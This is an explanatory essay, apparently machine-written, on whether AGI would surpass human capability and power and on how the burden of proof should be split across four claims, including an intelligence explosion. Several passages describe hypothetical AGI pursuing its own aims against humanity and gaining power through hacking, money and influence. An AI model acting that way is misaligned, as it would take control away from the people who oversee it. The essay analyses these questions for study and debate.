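# Would artificial general intelligence be more powerful than humans, and who has to prove it?

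## What is being claimed

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that matches a capable human at nearly all intellectual tasks, such as drafting a contract, learning a new language or finding the fault in a computer program. Several large companies aim to build one, and people disagree about what would follow if they succeeded. Some hold that an AGI would be one more mind among billions. Others hold that it would soon surpass humanity, mainly by designing better versions of itself. Each side also tends to think the other has the burden of proof, the duty to supply enough support for a claim.

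The debate involves several predictions, and a person can consistently accept some and reject others. Distinguishing them requires four terms that writers on the subject often use loosely: AGI, capability, power and superintelligence.

### AGI

Mark Gubrud first used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, for systems that rival or surpass the human brain and can be used in any job that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg coined it independently in 2001, and Ben Goertzel used it as the title of a book. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recount this history in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* and add that people now often use the term as shorthand for various kinds of highly capable AI.

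Current definitions of AGI require very different levels of ability. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires somewhat more, the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, but expressly excludes the pooled knowledge and skill of all such adults. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), a survey of forecasts, uses a far more demanding definition. Under it, an AGI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job, and must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

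Whether an AGI could do the work of the engineers who built it depends on how AGI is defined. A machine at the level of the median adult might well be unable to, since the median adult has never trained a neural network. A machine that meets the Forecasting Research Institute's definition could do so by definition, because AI engineering is a mainly non-physical occupation. Whether AGI would exceed humans also depends on the definition. No living person ranks in the top tenth of tax lawyers, actuaries, translators and software engineers all at once, so a machine that meets the more demanding definition already has a wider range of skill than any individual. Two people can therefore disagree about whether "AGI would exceed humans" while expecting the same machines.

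Some critics think that no threshold for AGI based on human ability will work. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no fixed reference point, because people differ in ability, education and access to tools, and nobody has agreed which tasks to count or how to combine them. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues instead that human cognition is not general, and so is a poor model of generality. Both are objections to a sharp threshold, but they are weaker objections to comparing AI systems with humans at all. Burnell and colleagues propose to give the same tasks, under the same conditions and with the same tools, to an AI system and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. They would then report what share of the sample the system beats on each of ten mental faculties, such as memory, reasoning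 and social cognition. The resulting profile would show where the system is strong or weak relative to those adults.

To count as AGI, a machine must reach a minimum level of ability across nearly all tasks. If its abilities are uneven, it will be well above that level in its strongest areas by the time it reaches it in its weakest. Genewein and colleagues therefore expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start.

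### Capability and power

Capability is how well a system performs intellectual tasks. Burnell and colleagues look at what a system can accomplish and leave open how it does so, so a claim about capability doesn't imply consciousness or human-like thought. They distinguish capability from propensities, which are what a system tends to do, such as how readily it takes risks. They would measure the whole system, including its built-in tools, though they admit this has the awkward implication that a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

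Power is how far an agent or group can achieve its aims in the world, even against resistance. It differs from intelligence, since a monarch of ordinary intelligence can start a war, while a chess program that can beat every grandmaster has no effect beyond the game.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, set out what lies between the two by writing effective power as a function:

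P = F(c, a, r, d, k; η)

Here c stands for the relevant cognitive capabilities, a for autonomy (how far the system acts without supervision), r for access to resources such as money, data and computation, d for the authority that people have delegated to it, k for its coordination with other people and systems, and η for the surrounding institutions and controls. The formula is not based on measurements, and Sienicki and Sienicki do not claim that every factor has to be present. It is still useful because it treats capability as one of several inputs to power. For example, a mediocre system that runs a payments network may have more power than a brilliant one that only answers questions, has no money and gives advice that nobody is bound to follow.

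Some writers close part of this gap by including autonomy in the definition of AGI. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) defines AGI as the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence, all at or above the level of top humans. An AGI in his sense acts independently, while one defined by capability alone might do nothing until somebody asks.

Capability has still mattered a great deal to human power. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, attributes the city of Tokyo and the Large Hadron Collider to human abilities such as planning, communicating, experimenting and cooperating. No single human could have built either, and he adds that people hold this power collectively and through the culture and technology they inherit.

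### Superintelligence

A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans, or whole human organisations, at nearly all intellectual tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's well-known definition is an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in virtually every domain of interest. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of his argument, calls this definition provocative but fuzzy. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) still uses the term and considers it more useful than "AGI", because abilities arrive unevenly and there is no clear point at which a system becomes AGI.

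Genewein and colleagues try to make the idea of superintelligence concrete. Such a system would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and it would need perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The experts are limited to 2010 technology because with unlimited technology they could first build a superintelligence and let it solve the problem.

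Superintelligence, like AGI, describes capability. A superintelligent system on an isolated computer that nobody used would still be superintelligent, even if it could have little effect on the world. Genewein and colleagues add that even a superintelligent system with every advantage would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, because physical and computational limits apply to any mind.

### Four claims

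With these terms in hand, the dispute comes apart into four claims:

- **A.** Machines can exceed human capability.
- **B.** AGI would have more power than humans even without exceeding any individual's capability.
- **C.** AGI would design better successors, a successor being a later AI system that an earlier one helped to design or train.
- **D.** That process would accelerate and go far.

Claim A is about what is possible, while the other three are about what would happen. C and D together make up the idea of an intelligence explosion, which the mathematician I. J. Good proposed in 1965. In an intelligence explosion, AI improves AI, the improved system is better at making the next improvement, and capability grows at an accelerating rate. Researchers call the loop itself recursive self-improvement.

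B can hold without C. An AGI might be no smarter than a competent accountant but run in ten million copies that work through the night and immediately share whatever any of them learns. If the copies were bad at AI research, or barred from it by law, they might never produce a successor. Together they might still become more powerful than the people around them, through their number, speed and coordination.

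C can be true without D. Suppose an AGI designs a successor that is ten points better on some scale of capability, that successor designs one five points better still, and each later gain is half the size of the one before. Every machine builds a better one, but the total improvement never reaches twenty points. Alternatively, the gains might stay the same size while each takes twice as long to find as the one before.

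The other combinations are also possible. Human engineers might build a superhuman machine without any help from AI, which would make A true and leave C undecided. If the loop in D went far enough, it would establish A, but it would not settle the question of power until somebody explained how that capability could take effect outside the data centre. Sienicki and Sienicki argue more generally that evidence for one step in an argument for catastrophe does not automatically support the whole path.

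### More powerful than whom

"More powerful than humans" doesn't specify which humans. The weakest version of the claim compares the machine with one person. An average company already has more power than any of its clerks, so a machine could be more powerful than one person and still change little.

Matching the best expert in each field is a much higher standard of capability. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) summarizes Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" scale, which moves toward this standard with levels at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentile of skilled adults. But matching the best experts is hardly a higher standard of power, since even the world's best virologist has little power beyond a laboratory and a reputation.

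Genewein and colleagues place superintelligence at the level of organisations that pool the work of thousands of people, comparing it with large corporations and entire research fields. Aguirre goes further and describes systems that could supplant companies, nations or civilisation as a whole.

The hardest opponent to beat is humanity with its own AI tools, and it gets stronger as AI advances because those advances also make people more capable. Genewein and colleagues considered a threshold of this kind, under which a system counts as superintelligent once adding a large group of humans to it makes virtually no difference to the results. They set it aside, partly because it is an even higher bar and partly because readers might conclude that humans had become obsolete, although humans would still have to direct the system towards anything they found worthwhile.

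In this last comparison, the AGI itself could belong to either side. If it does what people ask, its abilities count among humanity's tools, and there are no opposing sides to compare. The comparison that matters for questions of power is therefore between an AGI pursuing its own aims and humanity with the other AI systems it still controls.

### The opposing position

The opposing position is that AGI would not necessarily exceed human capability, or be powerful if it did. Its best-known defenders, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, and to remain a tool under human control (*AI as Normal Technology*, 2025).

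On capability, they reject the usual picture in which species and machines sit on one scale of intelligence. Human biology has barely changed since prehistory, but knowledge and tools have made humans immensely more powerful, and they regard AI as one more tool. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with AI. Chess is an exception, because fast calculation decides the game and a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine, but they think few real-world tasks are like that. In many others, chance limits how well anyone can do, and they believe skilled humans are already close to that limit. As tests of their view, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

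*AI as Normal Technology* accepts that AI capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely and that self-improvement might speed up research on AI methods without bound, but it denies that power must follow. Before a new method affects the world, people have to build products with it and adopt them, and organisations and laws have to change, which happens slowly. At each stage, people can restrict what a system is able to do. A later guide to the paper, by the same authors, applies this argument to recursive self-improvement. It argues that the obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems lie outside the systems, so a better technical design does not remove them. The paper makes no forecast about what might come after the world of far more advanced AI that it describes.

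The arguments about capability and power are independent. If a machine became the world's best forecaster of elections, that would weaken the argument about capability but not the one about power. The argument about power is weak in a different place, because Narayanan and Kapoor hold that many limits on AI systems are external and also that they *should* be, and limits that people have to maintain last only as long as people maintain them.

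The answer matters for catastrophic risk because people usually correct their mistakes with a technology after making them. They might be unable to do so if AI systems had more power than humanity and pursued aims that conflicted with human aims. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, accidents and misuse could still do great harm, but people would still be able to contain them.

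## What a burden of proof is, and how each side assigns it

When evidence cannot yet settle a dispute, people tend to argue over who has to prove what. A sceptic about the intelligence explosion points out that nobody has shown it will happen, and a believer answers that nobody has shown it won't. Both are right, so neither point is enough to decide what to believe in the meantime.

### Presumptions and burdens

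The English logician Richard Whately gave the classic account of the burden of proof in *Elements of Rhetoric* (1828). He wrote that some positions are already established and stand until somebody gives a sufficient reason against them. Such a position has a presumption in its favour, which makes it the default, and the burden of proof falls on whoever attacks it. A criminal court, for example, presumes that the defendant is innocent, so the prosecutor has to prove guilt. Whately insisted that a presumption is not a judgement of probability, so a court would presume innocence even in a town where nine in ten defendants were guilty.

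Douglas Walton, a Canadian philosopher of argumentation, distinguished two duties that are both called the "burden of proof". The burden of persuasion is the duty to have made the whole case by the end of the argument, and it stays with the same side throughout. The burden of producing evidence is the duty to make the next move, and it passes back and forth. Once a prosecutor has called a witness who saw the defendant at the scene, the defence needs to answer, although the prosecutor still has to persuade the jury. In the same way, when a sceptic names a specific obstacle to self-improving AI, believers need to answer, whichever side has the burden of persuasion.

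Courts need such rules because they must reach a verdict. The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford argued in 2007 that many other discussions have no such need. Someone who only wants to know how likely a claim is can gradually become more or less confident in it, without ever having to declare it proven. For belief, then, the burden of proof is the amount of evidence it would take to change a reasonable person's initial view. Decisions are different because people may have good reason to guard against something they think is unlikely.

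### When silence counts as evidence

An argument from ignorance concludes that a claim is false because no one has proved it, or true because no one has disproved it. Textbooks have long listed it as a fallacy. Hahn and Oaksford showed that some arguments of this kind are strong and others weak, and that probability theory explains the difference.

The explanation is easiest to follow in odds. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. New evidence changes them by a simple rule:

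new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if the claim is false)

Suppose a drug either harms nobody or harms one patient in a hundred. Ten patients take it and none falls ill. A harmful drug would produce that result about 90% of the time, so the result is very weak evidence that the drug is safe. If 500 patients take it and none falls ill, the evidence is much stronger, because a harmful drug would produce that result less than 1% of the time. Absence of evidence counts against a claim only to the extent that evidence would probably have appeared if the claim were true.

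In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) uses an argument of this kind against the intelligence explosion. He writes that, sixty years after I. J. Good proposed the idea, no AI system has shown sustained, open-ended, autonomous self-improvement. He holds that this absence requires a "Bayesian update" towards scepticism about near-term catastrophe, meaning a revision of the odds by the rule above.

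The size of that update depends on whether Good's prediction implied an explosion within those sixty years. Good predicted an explosion once a machine far surpassed people at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. No such machine existed between 1965 and 2025. Believers and sceptics alike should therefore have expected no explosion in those years, so the lack of one is not evidence for either side.

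Chalmers (2010) records in *The Singularity* that Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in 1996, expected an intelligence explosion by 2021. Both forecasts failed. That is a strong reason to trust the next dated forecast less, but a much weaker reason to doubt the mechanism behind such an explosion.

El Louadi has a better argument than the one about the sixty years. If AI systems were taking over their own development, he reasons, each improvement should take less human effort and computing power than the one before. But he reports that annual spending on research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion between 2020 and 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. This is the right kind of test because the two sides expect different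 results.

These figures are weak evidence, though. MMLU has a maximum score, so gains must shrink as systems approach it, however fast they are improving. El Louadi also stresses that human researchers conceived every major advance in AI methods from 2023 to 2025. If people were still doing the research, there was no reason to expect automation to lower its cost. The same figures would be much stronger evidence in a year when AI systems did most of the research.

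### "Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence"

The philosopher David Thorstad gives the best-developed argument for placing the burden on believers. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he disputes the claim that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until machines exceed humans by about as much as humans exceed mice. "Singularity" is another name for the intelligence explosion and its consequences.

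To show how much this assumes, Thorstad cites a model by Nick Bostrom in which machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. Thorstad considers such growth extraordinary and says its defenders must provide correspondingly extraordinary evidence. In his view, they need many excellent reasons to think it will actually happen. It is not enough to show that the growth is physically possible, that nothing rules it out, or that a few considerations point towards it. Until they supply those reasons, he thinks it right to give the hypothesis a low probability.

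In a footnote, Thorstad defines an extraordinary claim as one with a low prior probability, the probability that a person gives it before considering the evidence at hand. His principle then follows from the rule for odds. If the old odds are very low, the evidence has to be far more likely if the claim is true than if it is false for the new odds to be reasonably high. Few people would dispute that, but they can dispute whether the prior probability is low, so the argument depends on Thorstad's reasons for thinking it is.

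His main reason is that rapid growth usually slows down. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A well-known model published in 1960 fitted past growth well and implied that the population would become infinite by 2026, but demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

This is a good reason to start with a low probability for growth that continues through many orders of magnitude. It is a weaker reason to doubt smaller claims. AI progress might run at ten times its present pace for eighteen months and then slow down, just as population growth did, and the resulting machines could still outperform every human organisation. Believing in that scenario requires much less evidence than believing in Bostrom's curve.

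There is also a risk of counting the same consideration twice. Besides the point about extraordinary claims, Thorstad gives four more reasons for doubt: good ideas become harder to find, bottlenecks slow growth, physical limits stop it, and intelligence rises more slowly than the computing power behind it. These are largely the reasons growth processes level off, so someone who started from a low probability because growth usually levels off cannot lower it again by the full amount for each one. They can lower it further only if the obstacles are worse for AI than for the other processes in the comparison.

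### "Name the obstacle"

Believers often start by arguing that nothing marks the human level as a natural stopping point, since human brains are just what evolution happens to have produced so far. Chalmers says it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to an upper limit on intelligence. On this view, anyone who says that machines will stop near the human level is making the strange claim and has to explain what would stop them.

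Chalmers built this demand into his argument. He concludes that there will be superintelligence within centuries, "absent defeaters", and he attaches the same qualification to each premise. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard him present the argument, complained on the website of the think tank IEET that the phrase amounts to saying "absent anything that may get in the way". If so, the conclusion would be empty, because any process will continue unless something stops it.

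Chalmers's published definition of a defeater is narrower. It covers only things that prevent intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a law against building such machines, or a lack of interest in building them. Diminishing returns are not a defeater, because they would mean that the capacity itself runs out, which would make one of his premises false. An opponent who expects diminishing returns therefore has to reject that premise openly and defend the rejection.

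In a later reply to 26 commentaries on the article, Chalmers confirmed that he had wanted anyone who rejects the singularity to be clear about which premise they reject. He called the result partly successful. Three of the seven commentators he counted as wholehearted sceptics engaged with the arguments in detail.

Pigliucci's complaint still has some force on resource limits. Chalmers admits that the line between lacking a capacity and being unable to use it is blurry, and that these limits could fall on either side, but in practice he lists them among the defeaters. If a shortage of computing power counts as a defeater, self-improvement could stall for lack of chips shortly after AI reached the human level, and the conclusion would still hold. Many sceptics think this is the most likely outcome. To refute them, a believer has to argue that the resources will be available, which the clause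 cannot show.

The believers' default is also an argument from ignorance, and the same test applies to it. Nobody has found a barrier at the human level, but the strength of that evidence depends on how hard anyone has looked. Machines passed the best humans at chess and arithmetic without meeting a barrier, so the lack of a known one is fair evidence that machines can exceed humans. It is poor evidence that their progress would accelerate, because no AI system has yet improved itself through many generations far above the human level, so nobody could have run into a barrier there.

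Sceptics have done what believers ask. Thorstad names four specific obstacles, so the burden of producing evidence returns to believers. Chalmers would probably agree, since he says that opponents must identify where the argument fails and that proponents must argue that no such obstacle will arise.

### Starting from probabilities

A third approach presumes neither side is right. Each person states a probability and the reasons for it, then revises it as evidence comes in. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, takes this approach in *Automating AI Research* (2026). He estimates at least a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved. Thorstad asks for a low probability but gives no figure, so his position is harder to compare with Clark's and to check afterwards.

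Stating probabilities doesn't remove the disagreement. Suppose researchers obtain a result that is five times as likely if the self-improvement loop is strong than if it is weak. A sceptic who gave a strong loop a 2% chance moves from odds of 1 to 49 to odds of 5 to 49, or about 9%. Someone who gave it a 50% chance moves from odds of 1 to 1 to odds of 5 to 1, or about 83%. Both reasoned correctly from the same result, but the sceptic still thinks a strong loop is unlikely and the other person is fairly sure of it.

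In this example, "extraordinary evidence" means evidence that is 49 times likelier if the loop is strong than if it is not, which is what the sceptic needs to reach 50%. Three independent results of the kind just described would be more than enough, taking the sceptic to about 72%. But three tests of one company's model might all be misleading for the same reason, and would then be little stronger evidence than one.

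Good evidence of this sort may be scarce. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, finds no consensus on whether AI progress is more likely to accelerate or to plateau as AI does more of the research. The report says new data may not resolve the dispute, because the opposing views rest on different assumptions about how AI research works. If both sides would have predicted the same data, the ratio in the rule is close to one and nobody's odds should change much. A useful experiment therefore requires the two sides to commit to different predictions beforehand.

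People's starting assumptions about AI depend largely on what they compare it with. Thorstad compares it with other growth processes, most of which level off, so endless acceleration looks extravagant. Someone who expects AI to surpass humans can compare it with machines that outperform animals, such as aircraft, which fly faster than any bird, and cranes, which lift more than any elephant. Engineers met no barrier at the animal's level in either case, so by that comparison it looks extravagant to predict that thinking machines will stop at the human level.

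The two comparisons are compatible, and aircraft fit both. They overtook birds within a few decades of the first powered flight, but their speed later levelled off, and airliners today cruise no faster than those of the 1960s. Machines often pass a biological benchmark and then level off. The comparison with machines bears on whether AI can exceed humans, and the one with growth processes on how far and how fast it would go.

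### A separate burden for each claim

Much of the argument over the burden of proof comes from treating "the singularity" as one claim. The dispute consists of four claims, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | What supporters have to show | What opponents have to show |
|---|---|---|
| **A.** Machines can exceed human capability | That the human level is not a ceiling | A barrier at or near the human level |
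| **B.** AGI would have more power than humans even without exceeding any individual's capability | A route from numbers, speed and coordination to control over money, equipment or institutions | Limits on that route that would hold against an AGI with aims of its own |
| **C.** AGI would design better successors | AI that can do the whole job of producing a better system | A necessary part of the job that AGI could not do |
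| **D.** That process would accelerate and go far | Gains that outpace the growing difficulty of further gains, for many generations | A bottleneck or falling returns, and roughly where they would take effect |

The believers' default is strongest for claim A. Thorstad doesn't contest that claim much, since he grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence and directs his doubts at growth. His own default is strongest for claim D, where predicting more growth requires more evidence.

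Claim B has no obvious default, and an argument for it need not assume an intelligence explosion. Thorstad commends attempts to argue for catastrophic risk without that assumption but says that they create new burdens. Carlsmith, for example, relies on fairly ordinary abilities such as hacking, earning money and influencing people. Thorstad replies that showing how these could permanently disempower humanity would take a much more detailed argument. That is a fair demand of anyone who predicts catastrophe. B is the weaker claim that AGI would be more powerful than humans, which is easier to establish but still requires an account of how AGI would gain that power.

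Claim D presupposes C, so D can't be more likely than C. Clark's 60% is close to a probability for C. Since C can be true without D, someone could accept his figure and still give D a probability of only 5%.

### What expert opinion adds

Expert opinion is evidence to the extent that experts would say something different if the facts were different. A weather forecaster's warning is informative because the forecaster predicts sunshine on other days. Applying the rule for odds therefore means estimating how likely these experts would have been to say the same thing if the claim were false.

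For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. They found seven through published work on the subject, eight through conference workshops, and ten through personal networks and recommendations, including contacts from an AI safety training programme. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had done so before, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

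Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea of recursive self-improvement. But a person can call a risk severe while thinking it improbable, and in 16 of the interviews participants also raised technical doubts about explosive growth, most often because of limits on computing power. Together, these answers suggest that most participants saw an intelligence explosion as possible and alarming, but not necessarily likely.

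Among the participants, researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles that would take conceptual breakthroughs to overcome. To explain the difference, company researchers said that they had repeatedly seen objections turn out to be wrong, and one participant said that an academic who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Sceptics answered that companies dependent on investors have reason to exaggerate. Company participants added that strong believers tend to leave academia for industry jobs.

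If believers choose to work at AI companies, belief will be about as common among the staff whether or not it is right. The same holds for doubt in a profession that rewards doubt. This doesn't make either group wrong, but it means that a simple count of opinions is very little evidence for either side, and that people's reasons matter more than how many people share them.

Field and colleagues don't claim to have measured a consensus. Their sample was not random, and about one in seven of the people they invited took part. A single author developed the themes used to analyse the interviews, and the team used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to sort participants' positions into categories. The study documents well why informed people disagree, but it is a poor basis for estimating how many hold each view.

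In September 2026, GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* made a more direct case, arguing that automating AI research could compress years of progress into months or less. Only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI, and copies of a sufficiently capable system could add the equivalent of millions more. The paper has 22 authors, according to 董's Chinese news report *AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of the methods behind current AI, as well as Clark, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz.

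The list of authors is weaker evidence than it looks. People join a paper because they agree with it, so 22 names are not 22 independent judgements. Yann LeCun, often grouped with Hinton and Bengio as a founder of modern AI, took no part, according to the Romanian HotNews.ro report *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*. Some of the authors also work for companies whose value rises with expectations about AI. El Louadi argues that talk of catastrophe helps the dominant firms present themselves as the only credible guardians of safety. But these authors signed in a personal capacity and asked for government oversight of their own industry, including limits on how fast capabilities may grow, which is hard to see as ordinary salesmanship.

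The researchers' conclusions are also more cautious than the headlines suggested. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report, notes that they treat the intelligence explosion as uncertain. They accept that hardware limits, the difficulty of automating all of the research, or diminishing returns could slow or prevent it.

The paper's most useful contribution to the dispute is a set of estimates that don't depend on anyone's reputation. As 董 reports, it cites estimates of the returns to research, meaning how many times AI efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. A value above 1 means that, once AI does the research, each round of progress more than makes up for the added difficulty of the next. The central estimates for three areas of AI research run from about 1.2 to 1.9. If AI research became fully automated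 and similar returns continued, AI progress could be ten times as fast after about a year and a half, by the paper's calculation.

These estimates account for Thorstad's point that good ideas become harder to find, and suggest that the growing difficulty is not severe enough to stop the acceleration. They meet the burden of producing evidence, so sceptics now have to explain why returns would fall below 1 or why some of the work would be hard to automate. The burden of persuasion on claim D stays with the believers. The estimates use data from years when people did most of the research, and the calculation assumes that the same returns will hold after machines take over.

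## Whether machines could exceed human ability

Machines already outperform the best humans at chess and arithmetic, but claim A, that machines can exceed human capability, is about intellectual work in general, including designing clinical trials and negotiating treaties. Since the claim is about what is possible, its supporters only have to show that people could build such machines, not that anyone will.

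### The argument from brains

Human brains are physical objects, so physics permits human-level intelligence. Brains evolved under restrictions that don't apply to machines. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, a body that often went hungry could feed only so much brain tissue, and neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second. A computer can fill a warehouse and draw as much power as a town. Evolution also favoured skill at mathematics only as far as it helped people survive and reproduce. These differences support Chalmers's view that evolution is unlikely to have come close to an upper limit on intelligence.

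AI Impacts (2022), a research project on the future of AI, gives a more careful version of the argument and finds a gap in its first step. No single brain proves that a machine could do every human job, because no person can do them all. A brain may have room for the knowledge of only one career, in which case a machine that could do any job might need far more storage than a brain and cost far more to run.

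AI Impacts considers all human brains together. Humanity as a whole can do every human job, and each task requires only the labour of the person who does it. This shows that a large collection of minds can have the full range of human abilities, but not that one compact machine could. AI Impacts therefore defines superhuman AI as a *set* of systems that together match people at virtually all tasks and substantially surpass them at some. That is enough for claim A, since a thousand specialist programs could together exceed human ability even if none of them could do everything.

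The argument also requires that tasks leave room for improvement above the human level. Some leave little or none. A careful adult never loses at tic-tac-toe, and a superintelligence could hardly choose a much better lunch from a menu than the diner would. Go turned out to leave plenty. AI Impacts thinks many tasks are like Go, and adds that a machine could do even the others faster or more cheaply. But it admits that it has not seen a careful count of tasks like Go, so this premise rests on examples.

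Removing a restriction may not always help. Genewein and colleagues discuss a suggestion by the computer scientist Neil Lawrence that people benefit from taking in and giving out information more slowly than their brains process it, because this forces them to condense experience into abstractions. A machine that reads several books in seconds may never need to form them. Genewein and colleagues reply that models seem to learn human abstractions from human data, at least to some degree, but they consider it unclear whether that is enough.

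Something can be physically possible even if nobody is able to make it. AI Impacts gives the example of a waterfall that exactly repeats the movement of every drop in Niagara Falls over the last ten minutes. Such a waterfall is possible, because it has just existed, but nobody could build it. AI Impacts thinks intelligence is different, and there is good reason to agree, because the waterfall has to match one exact arrangement, while a builder of intelligent machines can use any design that works. AI systems already do many human tasks at some level, which also suggests that workable designs are not impossibly rare.

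### Many abilities and no single scale

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in a 2017 essay that the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which no human could do, yet nobody concludes that squirrels are smarter than people. In Kelly's view, different minds are good at different things, and there is no single scale on which machines could overtake humans.

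Claim A doesn't require intelligence to be a single scale. Suppose someone scores a machine and a person on a hundred abilities. If the machine is ahead on sixty and behind on forty, which of them is more intelligent depends on how much weight each ability gets. If the machine is ahead on all hundred, it comes out ahead whatever the weights. Kelly's objection therefore applies to machines with mixed results, including every present system, but it doesn't rule out a machine that is better at everything.

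Some researchers have nevertheless tried to construct a single scale. Genewein and colleagues use one that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007:

intelligence of an agent = sum over all tasks of 2^(−K) × V

Here V is the agent's expected reward on a task, and K is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes the task. The sum covers every task that a computer could simulate. Simpler tasks count for more, and a task whose description is ten bits longer gets about a thousandth of the weight. A theoretical agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score, but no computer could run AIXI or calculate any agent's exact score.

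This shows that a single scale is possible, but the scale may not measure what people care about. Most of the tasks in the sum would interest nobody, and the length of a task's description depends partly on the programming language used to write it.

Another difficulty is that even when a machine is plainly better than any human at a task, how much better depends on the choice of scale. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) illustrates this with chess ratings. The Elo rating is a logarithm of a player's underlying strength, so each gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by ten. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo points, which is the same as exponential growth in those odds, and neither description is more correct.

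### Learning from human examples

Language models first learn by predicting text, most of which people wrote. A perfect predictor of human writing would reproduce human mistakes along with human knowledge, so these models might level off near human ability. They could still surpass any one person in breadth, because they learn from doctors, lawyers and programmers at once. But it is harder to see how imitation could make them better at medicine than the best doctor. The supply of good text is also limited, and Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that it will run out later this decade.

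*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) explains why writing their own training data is not enough to make models better. If a new model learns only to reproduce the old one's output, perfect training produces a copy. Imperfect training produces a different model, but nothing in the procedure makes it a better one. Over several generations, the models may lose rare information and exaggerate their own errors, which researchers call model collapse. To improve, a system needs a check that doesn't depend on its own output, such as an experiment, a measurement or a program that verifies proofs.

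The check can be automated. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, and the rules of each game determined who had won. Developers now apply a similar method to language models. The model attempts many problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* attributes the rapid progress in mathematics partly to its answers being either right or wrong. Five years ago, an OpenAI model scored 55% on a set of school problems, while children aged nine to twelve scored 60%.

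The human-data ceiling is therefore a serious objection only where there is no good way to check a model's answers. For example, no program can check whether advice on a marriage or a foreign policy was wise. Ord thinks that performance in such areas may level off even with unlimited computing power.

### Problems that more thought barely helps

Intelligence of any kind helps little with some problems. The weather, for example, is chaotic, so tiny measurement errors grow until they ruin the forecast. If the errors doubled every two days, measurements ten times as accurate would extend the useful forecast by less than a week, and another tenfold improvement would add only the same amount again.

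The time that experiments take is another kind of limit. Genewein and colleagues point out that living organisms and economies run in real time, and nobody can simulate them precisely enough to avoid waiting for results. A drug trial that has to follow patients for ten years takes ten years no matter who designed it. But a better scientist could pick the right drug on the first attempt instead of the fifth.

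These limits apply to people as well. They reduce a machine's possible lead and what it could do with its intelligence, but they are no reason to expect machines to stop below the best humans. They would undermine claim A only if most intellectual work were like forecasting the weather or ordering lunch, with people already close to the limit. AI Impacts has not found a careful count of how much work is like that, so nobody can give an exact figure. Research, engineering and strategy probably have more room for improvement, since the best people in those fields still differ greatly from one another and are often wrong.

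### Where the ceiling might be

Progress in AI must stop somewhere, and Ord lists six places where it might:

- **Intelligence itself.** Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments, could not predict some chaotic systems and could lose a game that was unfair from the start.
- **Resources.** The solar system has only one star, and expanding beyond it would be slow.
- **Hardware.** The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
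- **Methods.** The best possible neural network may make much worse use of computing power than some other design would.
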